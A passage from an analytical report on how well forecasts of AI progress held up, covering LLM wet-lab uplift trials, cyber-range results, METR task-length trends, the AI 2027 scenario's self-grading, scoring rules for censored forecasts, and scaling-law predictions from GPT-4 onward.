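That second group mainly had to predict the result of an experiment, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomized trial that gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use LLMs from mid-2025, some without their biosecurity safeguards. The institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each half would complete all three tasks.

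| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters overestimated AI. About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. But a result as low as 5.2% would have been extremely unlikely if the true success rate with LLMs had been 27%. The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, even though the question was about laboratory work. Parry and colleagues caution against drawing a firm conclusion from one noisy result.

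The two errors are compatible because the questions measured different things. A model's ability to answer hard questions about experiments does not guarantee that it can get a beginner through them. Superforecasters and biologists underestimated a test score, but they overestimated "uplift", or how much AI helps people, when they forecast it directly. Epoch AI apparently had the virology study's test score in mind when it wrote that they had drastically underestimated uplift. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), writing for SecureBio in *2025 in Review*, say that the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk remains an open question.

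A forecast of when AI will be able to "help novices" can therefore look right or wrong depending on the measure. *AI and biological risk* gives late 2025 as one forecaster's median date for when AI could help novices acquire and deploy biological weapons. The trial suggests that this was too early, at least for the laboratory work. But OpenAI reached a High rating for weapons risk in 2025, which suggests that the date was about right. AI Digest's respondents had given that rating only a 30% chance.

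As in the institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy was little related to their beliefs about the larger risk. A quarter of the forecasters put the risk of an outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The 15 people who had forecast the trial best gave a median of 0.18%, not far below the whole group's 0.3%.

After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Estimates for hypothetical future trials also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the result, and people can converge on a wrong number. Some of their new forecasts are easier to test. If Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, the median forecaster expected 7% of the LLM group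 to succeed. Half of the forecasters answered between 6% and 7.5%, although most of them had misjudged the LLM group's success rate in the original trial by a wide margin.

### Cyber capabilities

In a 2024 paper on dangerous-capability evaluations, Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 1.0 models for skills such as hacking, persuasion and copying themselves to other computers, and found no strong dangerous capabilities. The company also had professional forecasters estimate when future models would pass the tests, and their median dates fell in the second half of the 2020s. Part of that period is still to come, so most of these forecasts can't yet be shown to be too early.

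Forecasts of cyber capabilities are the easiest to compare with later results. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could compromise a well-protected company's network.

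AISI's network is also not one of DeepMind's tests, which were mostly self-contained hacking puzzles, so it can't resolve those forecasts. If one accepts it as a rough substitute, a capability that arrived in 2026 is within a few years of any date in the second half of the decade. That error would be much smaller than the one on the virology test, but a forecast that covers five years is also easy to get right.

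Forecasts that extended the recent trend in AI cyber capabilities would have underestimated progress. AISI measures these capabilities with the same kind of 80% time horizon that LEAP's panel forecast for software. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The revision cut the time implied for a tenfold increase from about 27 months to about 16. AISI then found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had significantly outperformed the faster trend. It had warned that its curve was not a prediction, but anyone who used the November curve to schedule safeguards would have been late within months.

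The date when a model is found to have a capability depends partly on how much text testers let it generate and how many attempts they give it. AISI found that recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times as much text generation as tests usually allow, and solved some tasks for the first time when given more. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A forecasting question about when a capability will arrive should therefore specify the test, the limit on generated text and the number of attempts.

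### Scoring a date that has not arrived

Many of the capabilities in these surveys have not yet appeared, or nobody has tested for them. Statisticians call such cases censored. In medical trials, for example, some patients are still alive when the trial ends. Researchers don't know how long those patients will live, only that they survived past the end of the trial, but leaving them out would badly bias the results.

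The log score can use this partial information. Let F(t) be the probability that a forecaster gave to the capability arriving by date t. If one test at date a did not find the capability and a later one at date b did, then

log score = −ln(F(b) − F(a))

and if the capability had still not arrived at the grading date T,

log score = −ln(1 − F(T))

Under the second formula, forecasters score better the more probability they placed on dates after T, including "never". The score doesn't depend on which later date they favored, because nobody knows yet which one is right.

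Suppose that at the start of 2025 two people forecast when models will reach five dangerous capabilities. For each capability, the first person gives a 20% chance of arrival by the end of 2025 and 50% by the end of 2026. The second gives 5% and 15%. Models reach none of the five in 2025 and only one in 2026. The first person had given that capability a 30% chance of arriving in 2026, and the second had given it 10%.

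| Forecaster | Score on the arrival | Score on each pending capability | Average over all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (earlier dates) | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Second (later dates) | 2.30 | 0.16 | 0.59 |

Lower scores are better, so the second person is ahead. Counting only the capability that had arrived would put the first person ahead, 1.20 to 2.30, and would favor anyone who forecast early dates, however unreasonable. The second person could still fall behind if the other four capabilities arrive in 2027.

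The Brier score ranks the two people in the same order on the single question of whether each capability would arrive by the end of 2026, with 0.25 for the first and 0.16 for the second. In either case, the grader has to choose the grading date in advance, because waiting for a striking result and grading the forecasts the next day favors the people who expected it soon.

The virology forecast became well known because the capability arrived so early. A fair score for the respondents would include the other scenarios they considered and give credit for each one that has not come true. Someone would also have to test for those capabilities, because one that hasn't been tested for may already exist.

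### Safeguards timed to a forecast

A developer that plans to have safeguards ready by the median date will be late half the time, even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated. The right date depends on how much worse it is to be late than early. Suppose a year of having the capability without safeguards is ten times as bad as a year of unnecessary safeguards. Safeguards are then worth having once the chance that the capability has arrived exceeds about 10%. The forecaster described earlier, who had a median of six years and assumed the same chance of arrival each month until it happened, would reach 10% after 11 months. A developer using that threshold would have safeguards by the end of 2025, while one waiting for the median would have them by the end of 2030. Both dates are too late for the virology test, the first by eight months and the second by more than five years.

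The institute's conditional forecasts allow a rough estimate of the harm from delaying safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus and the safeguards came five years later, the experts' figures imply about a 6.1% chance of a large epidemic over those five years, compared with 2.0% with the safeguards in place. That difference of about 4 percentage points means at least 4,000 additional expected deaths. These results depend on the experts' annual risk estimates of 1.25% and 0.4%, which nobody has been able to check.

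Many safety plans try to avoid forecasting dates by testing models regularly and acting when a warning sign appears. These plans still rely on a forecast that the warning will come early enough. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), the dangerous capability may appear together with the warning sign, or so soon after it that the next scheduled test comes too late. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should openly state and defend such assumptions, including the assumption that their forecasts are accurate enough to act on. On AISI's figures, the length of cyber task that models can manage would grow by a factor of about 1.7 between tests six months apart if it doubles every 8 months, and by about 2.4 if it doubles every 4.7 months.

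A developer's safeguards also cover only its own models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its protections. AISI found in 2026 that, in cyber tests, these models trailed the best ones by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It did not know whether they would catch up with the latest jumps in capability as quickly. If they do, protections outside the AI companies, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would have to be ready within months of a dangerous capability first appearing. TIME noted in 2025 that the law did not require companies to screen those orders.

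Some precautions don't depend on knowing when models will become dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) found that many of the experts it consulted on AI and biology were unsure about timelines but confident that risks could already be meaningfully reduced. The case for acting early is strongest for measures that require few resources or are useful anyway, since a forecast date that turns out to be five years too late does little damage if people have already acted.

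## AI 2027 and the trend in task length

Two well-known forecasts from the spring of 2025 extended curves to predict AI progress in general, as others have done for cyber capabilities. METR fitted a trend to the length of software tasks that AI models could complete. AI 2027, by the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. It includes figures for benchmarks, revenue and computing power along the way.

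### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, estimated it from 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so, and the longest about 30 hours. METR timed skilled people on the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. For 21 tasks it had to rely on researchers' estimates. It then gave each model about eight attempts at each task and fitted a curve:

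chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the model has a 50% chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon at the time, 59 minutes, and succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 1, which gives the model a 20% chance of success on a four-hour task.

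A model with a one-hour horizon can't necessarily do whatever a professional does in an hour. On five real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times. The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

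### The forecast of March 2025

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 212 days (about seven months), with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. They trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction.

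They then extended the line to a horizon of one month of work (167 hours). Their 80% interval for its arrival ran from late 2028 to early 2031. The steeper trend of 2024 and early 2025 pointed to 2027 or early 2028, but they had less confidence in it because it rested on only six models.

The 80% interval covered errors in measuring the past trend. It left out future changes in the growth rate and the differences between METR's tasks and real work, which Kwa and colleagues considered the larger sources of uncertainty. They gave no figures for this wider uncertainty, so nobody can score it. They did expect that training models to act over many steps would probably speed up the trend.

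### Twenty months later

A time horizon of one hour in March 2025 would grow to about seven hours by November 2026 if it doubled every seven months (2^(20/7) = 7.2), and to 32 hours if it doubled every four months (2^5). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

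Growth from one hour to 27 is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. Doubling times of 171 and 249 days, the ends of the 2025 confidence interval, would have given about 12 and 5 hours. Anyone who treated that interval as a forecast would have been overconfident as well as too low. Task length was already growing faster among 2024's models, doubling every 104 days, but extending that trend would have given about 58 hours, roughly twice the actual length.

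The acceleration was visible well before November. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025 and 185 days in 2024. He had thought there were reasonable arguments for even faster progress that year, with a horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes.

Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Tenfold annual growth means doubling every 3.6 months, the rate that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. The slowdown had not come by then, but the forecast period runs through 2027.

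The 2025 forecast for a one-month horizon also looks too late. Growing from 27 hours to one month (167 hours) would take 2.6 more doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach one month around September 2027. Even at the old rate of seven months, it would do so around June 2028, before the forecast's 80% interval begins.

### The tasks changed too

These calculations compare horizons measured on different sets of tasks. METR had little choice but to change the tasks, because models were becoming too capable for the old set to measure. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already considered the larger suite nearly saturated, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

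The January expansion shows how much a change of tasks can affect the results. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times that of the first GPT-4 on the old tasks and 91 times on the new ones. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Comparisons on a single suite are therefore more reliable, even though they cover less time. The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about one hour and shows what each doubling time would have predicted:

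| Later model | Tasks | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, nine months later | The original 170 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, a year later | The expanded 228 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | About 12 hours |
| Best public model in November 2026 | New, harder tasks | 7 hours | 32 hours | Up to 27 hours |

The seven-month trend is too slow in every row, so the change of tasks can't be the whole explanation. But the measurements are rough. Opus 4.5's interval on the original tasks ran from 1.8 to 21 hours, which includes the seven-month prediction. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, which warns that it is noisy.

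Part of the noise comes from METR's own analysis. Correcting a modeling mistake in March cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). The human times are also uncertain, because METR had successfully timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite and estimated the rest.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the trend depends on the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the November tasks differ in scale from the old ones by that factor, the 27 hours would correspond to about 12 or 62 hours on the old scale, depending on the direction of the mismatch, and the doubling time since March 2025 would be 5.6 or 3.4 months, respectively.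 The mismatch would have to be nearly fourfold to restore the seven-month doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, an error that would change the trend itself.

Increasing task length by the same factor can also require different amounts of improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models with a more flexible curve, which did better on proper scoring rules. It found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. A model needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models had passed the easier range by March 2025, so it inflated the growth in the old trend more than in the recent one.

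The trend may also be specific to work that a computer can check. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of AI capability but noted that these measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models on automatically graded answers. Some of METR's November tests called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

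### How the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027

AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In February 2026 its authors compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They expressed the result as a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1x means that reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5x means that it is moving half as fast:

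pace = time the scenario took to reach a level / time reality took to reach it

OpenAI's market value, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out. In AI 2027, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two or three months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so progress was between 0.33x and 0.5x the predicted pace. If a quantity hasn't reached its predicted level yet, a grader can instead calculate what share of the predicted rise has occurred.

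The authors put overall progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%. Averages over the 15 single predictions were higher, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them were about computing power, which grew mostly at the predicted pace. If those seven averaged exactly 100%, the other eight must have averaged about 53%. The authors preferred the category figures because they consider computing power less informative than direct measures of what AI can do. Their argument is reasonable, but they chose the averaging method after the results were available.

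The choice matters for anyone who uses the multiplier to move the scenario's dates. AI 2027 covers 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. Stretching that period in proportion gives these dates for superintelligence:

| Average used | Pace | Scenario's end date at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest category average | 58% | Early 2030 |
| Authors' overall estimate | 65% | Mid-2029 |
| Mean of single predictions | 75% | Late 2028 |
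| Median of single predictions | 84% | Mid-2028 |

The authors' own final estimate was mid-2030, because they also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

### Why the multiplier is not a proper score

AI 2027 can't be graded with a proper scoring rule, because it gives a single path with no ranges or probabilities. The path was also faster than some of its authors expected. It has AI outperforming the best human coders in March 2027, while co-author Eli Lifland's median date for this was 2030. Progress slower than the scenario's (a pace below 1x) therefore doesn't show that his beliefs were wrong.

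Averaging multipliers also lets errors cancel. If reality moves at 0.5x the predicted pace on one prediction and 1.5x on another, the average is 1x, a perfect grade. A scenario at 0.9x on both would get a worse grade despite being much closer each time. A proper score would penalize the two large misses more than the two small ones. The multiplier can still be useful for adjusting the dates of later events, as intended, but it doesn't measure accuracy.

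The measured pace of progress also depends heavily on the starting point. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software issues, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, so the gain was 2.5 points instead of 13, or about 0.19x the predicted pace. But a reader in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion started by tdo (2025), put the record at about 64% when the scenario was released. From that starting point, the gain was 10.5 points instead of 21, or 0.5x the predicted pace.

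The prediction was 10.5 points too high. A forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5 points starting from 72%, or by 10.5 starting from 64%, so AI 2027 did no better than that simple baseline on this question. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also forecast too high on the same benchmark.

### Developer speed-up and two versions of a curve

The scenario's other clear miss was on uplift, the authors' term for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a reply from the authors' side said the multiplier of 17% was so low mainly because they had changed their minds about the level of uplift, not its growth. After they wrote AI 2027, METR published a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. After seeing it, the authors lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. Their new estimate for late 2025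 was about the same as their original one for the start of the year.

A made-up example shows how this produces a very low multiplier. Suppose the predicted uplift rises from 1.10x to 1.30x in a year, while the actual uplift rises from 1.00x to 1.13x. The actual increase is 65% of the predicted one. Measured from the mistaken starting point of 1.10x, however, the rise to 1.13x is only 15% of the predicted increase. The AI Futures Project has said the grade is arguably too harsh for this reason. But the starting point was part of the forecast, and someone who thinks AI is already speeding up research when it isn't will expect the later stages too soon.

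AI 2027's score on METR's time horizon depends on which curve is treated as the forecast, because the published graph contained an error. Progress in the 80% horizon was 0.66x that of the published curve, but 1.04x that of a corrected curve from the same model. The corrected curve is a fairer test of the authors' reasoning, but readers in 2025 could see only the published one. The authors also chose the corrected curve from many simulated paths because it reached the scenario's milestone in March 2027.

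The end of 2026 will be a harder test of the corrected curve, which puts the 80% horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by then. In March 2025 the 80% horizon was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, the 50% horizon of 27 hours reported in November corresponds to an 80% horizon of between five and six hours, less than a twentieth of the prediction. Because the curve steepens so quickly, a gap that large can amount to a delay of only some months, but a forecast of 120 hours would still be badly wrong.

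The AI Futures Project graded most of its descriptive predictions as on pace. It had expected AI agents that were impressive but unreliable, and strong enough in biology to worry their developers. Some of these predictions were easy, and the project acknowledged that a passage about how companies train models was already true at publication. It overestimated the leading company's advantage over its competitors, predicting a lead of 3 to 9 months and later judging that it was 2 months at most.

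### Later gradings

In mid-2026 the authors raised their estimate of the pace to 70–90%. The increase is hard to interpret because they also changed the list of predictions. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one they had missed on SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Their largest error was now on public concern about AI, which had hardly moved in the poll they used. That error counts against the scenario but has little bearing on how fast AI is improving.

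*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the same curves with data from work inside OpenAI and Google on the tasks their models complete 80% of the time. Naam calculated that AI 2027's horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 114 times as long as Google's. Horizons inferred from METR's trend and the models' general capability scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

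Much of that gap could come from what the companies measured. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and its contractors work slowly on unfamiliar code, which alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18. A constant gap would also not change the doubling time. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than either curve between June and October 2026, although four months is a short period for judging a trend.

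The latest evidence on uplift is more favorable to AI 2027, which projected that AI would be speeding up software research by 1.9x at the end of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that real progress is several months ahead of the scenario. He bases this on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably in large part because of AI's own contribution. The two figures are not directly comparable, since METR's covers all progress in capabilities and AI 2027's covers only the speed of software research. METR's estimate also ranged from about 1.3x to 3x, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether the scenario is now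 behind or ahead of real progress.

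## Scaling-law predictions from GPT-4 onward

METR's trend and AI 2027 were forecasts of what the best models would do by a given date. A company about to train a model makes a narrower forecast of how well that one model will perform, given the computing power ("compute") it will use. The company trains a series of small models, fits a scaling law to their results and extrapolates to the large one. It can then check the forecast against the trained model, usually within months.

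### GPT-4's loss and coding scores

OpenAI made the best-known forecasts of this kind for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The first was of the model's loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and its loss is the average of −ln p over the pieces that actually came next. Loss is therefore the model's own log score as a forecaster of text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the fitted curve as

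L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the compute used in training. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the "irreducible" loss, a floor that remains however large the model is, because text is partly unpredictable.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. It fitted a scaling curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

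OpenAI also forecast something closer to what users care about, the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The curve for this was

−(average of ln pass rate) = αC^(−k)

and the models behind it had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. An average of logarithms doesn't determine the ordinary pass rate. An average of −0.5 could mean that a model solves each of two problems 61% of the time, or that it always solves one and solves the other 37% of the time, for an average of 68%.

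OpenAI registered these predictions before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The published chart shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI reported that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, and that the main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The formula may partly explain this, because it has no equivalent of the constant c and so implies that pass rates approach 100% with enough compute. A few faulty or ambiguous problems would prevent that.

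The hardest problems were left out because some models never solved them, and the logarithm of a zero pass rate is minus infinity. The method works only if every model solves every problem at least once in a large number of attempts. It can forecast improvement on tasks that small models occasionally solve, but it can't forecast the abilities they lack, which are often what a safety team wants to know about.

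OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which models judge whether a bet was a good decision when luck made a good bet lose or a bad bet win. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but GPT-4 reversed it. OpenAI had not registered a forecast for this task.

All of OpenAI's forecasts were single values without intervals, so nobody can check their calibration. They are also weaker evidence than seven separate successes would be, because the loss and the six groups of problems all came from one training run.

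### Why distance matters even for loss

Small errors in a fitted curve grow with the distance of the extrapolation. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor falls with compute C as C^(−0.05), but the fit gives C^(−0.045). The forecast for that part will be 1.2% too high with ten times as much compute and 4.7% too high with 10,000 times as much. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) illustrates this with simulated training runs, where the 90% band around the forecast widens steadily beyond the last run. That band is too narrow for real use because it assumes that the formula is right and the floor is known.

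The floor is especially hard to estimate from small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted separate laws to different samples of 128 runs, using models of 4 million to 34 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The laws agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, because each sample gave a very different estimate of the floor. In a comparison of two model designs, the one that was behind eventually overtook the other if each had its own floor, but not if they shared one.

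The small models also have to be well tuned. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 or 16 training configurations at each size, they could not find a reliable law. With 256, the law was accurate for a model about eight times larger than the largest in the fit. OpenAI's success over a factor of 10,000 in compute was therefore a considerable achievement, and other developers can't assume that fitting the same formula will match it.

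### From loss to a benchmark score

A good forecast of loss can still leave a benchmark score uncertain. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed the calculation from each model's log probability for the correct answer to the final score, checking at each step how closely the results for individual questions tracked compute.

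The log probability tracked compute well. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between them was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Converting the log probability back into a probability doesn't change the order of the models, so a rank correlation stays the same.

The correlations weakened most at the next step. A model spreads its probability over everything it could write, so a grader divides the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of the answer options. After this division, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75, because the result now also depended on the probabilities of the wrong options, which change as models grow.

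Finally, accuracy gives a model one point if it assigns the correct option the highest probability and zero otherwise, which weakened the correlation further. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, a model puts 40% on the right answer to a question with four options. It gets the point if it spreads the other 60% evenly across the wrong options, but not if it puts all 60% on one of them.

A made-up question shows how steady progress in the first quantity can disappear from the last:

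| Model | Probability of correct answer | Its −ln p | Strongest wrong option | Other two options | Share for correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 3.91 | 1% | 1% each | 40% | 1 |
| Medium | 4% | 3.22 | 6% | 1% each | 33% | 0 |
| Large | 8% | 2.53 | 5% | 1% each | 53% | 1 |

The loss on the correct answer falls by the same amount with each increase in model size, but the small and large models answer correctly while the medium one does not. The medium model has learned enough to assign one wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one.

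These effects need not cancel over a whole benchmark. If a model assigns 40% probability to the right answer on every question, its accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how it divides the other 60% among the wrong answers. A forecaster would therefore need to predict the probability of the most likely wrong answer to each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together, which might help, but that the probabilities of wrong answers could differ by several orders of magnitude even when the probability of the right answer was the same.

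Schaeffer and colleagues also graded the models with Brier scores, a smoother measure that treats their probabilities for the options as forecasts. This reduced predictability only a little further after the division step, but it could not recover what that step had lost.

All-or-nothing grading of long answers causes a similar problem, because it makes steady improvement in the individual steps look like a sudden jump in the score. A model that gets each step right half the time solves a ten-step problem 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time.

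### How often benchmark scores follow a curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to extrapolate.

The 39% counts tasks whose scores lay close to one kind of curve, not forecasts that came true, and a different formula might fit some of the other tasks. The figure also depends on the setup. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and three showed clearly different trends between the groups. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups had used different models, question formats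 and numbers of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which training data appeared better for a task.

Newer methods are meant to learn the shape of the curve instead of assuming it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network, trained on the histories of many public models, that predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual pieces of text. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, which is 44% lower than the 3.56% error of a standard S-shaped curve, a sensible baseline. However, this was an easier task than OpenAI had with GPT-4, because the network was given part of each model's progress.

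### Forecasting from scores near zero

When every small model scores close to zero, there is no trend to extend. A method described by van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, creates one by giving the models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution or a solution with some words masked. Even weak models then solve some problems. The researchers fit a single curve to all the results, in which accuracy depends on

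β₁C + β₂H + β₃

where C is now the logarithm of compute (or of the number of parameters) and H is the amount of help. An S-shaped function turns this sum into a score between a floor and a ceiling. Setting H to zero for a larger model gives its predicted score without hints.

They tested the method on Delphi, a series of models trained in the same way at different sizes. The largest scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The hinted forecast came within 3 points of that score using models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's compute. A standard curve fitted to the same models predicted about half the actual score, 13 points too low, and was still 12 points too low when the fit included models with a tenth of the compute.

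This result came from the most demanding kind of hint, in which a stronger "teacher" model that has seen the solution influences each word of the answer. It also required extra training runs. Across nine forecasts based on different numbers of small models, the average error was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged repeated runs and 10.2 points when they used only the original run at each size.

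Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of hints, because the standard curve can be very inaccurate when it is fitted to scores near zero. In one case, it predicted almost 100% for a model that scored 12%, an error of 88 points. A forecast of no change would have missed by only about 12 points. The hinted forecast missed by 3, so it also beat the no-change forecast, but by much less. The forecasts in the main results were again single values.

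### Predicting scores from other scores

The number of models a single developer has trained limits the methods described so far. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used standard benchmark scores for 77 public models from 21 families. It found that three underlying numbers accounted for about 97% of the variation in those scores. The first, which alone explained nearly 80%, was roughly general ability. The others mostly reflected reasoning and programming.

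Calling these three numbers S, they predicted a model's error rate on a new task as

error rate = h / (1 + e^(−(β·S + α)))

where h, β and α come from fitting the formula to weaker models. Within a family, S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, which is why compute alone predicts poorly across families.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. It predicted several abilities that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because they seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain size. It also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps) from models no better than GPT-3.5. However, the researchers tested the agent predictions on few models, because they held out only the top-scoring tenth on each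 of two agent benchmarks.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" published its fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them on future models, which is rare in this field. By September it had tested them on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was much larger than any model in the fit. It reported that the predictions remained accurate. Since the formulas were fixed before these models came out, this is better evidence than a test on models that were already available.

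The test is still limited. The formulas need a model's standard benchmark scores, so they can't forecast its performance before it is trained. They also give a single score without a range. The researchers graded their own predictions. Strong new models may also have been close to the maximum on some of the tasks, where an S-shaped curve is unlikely to be far off.

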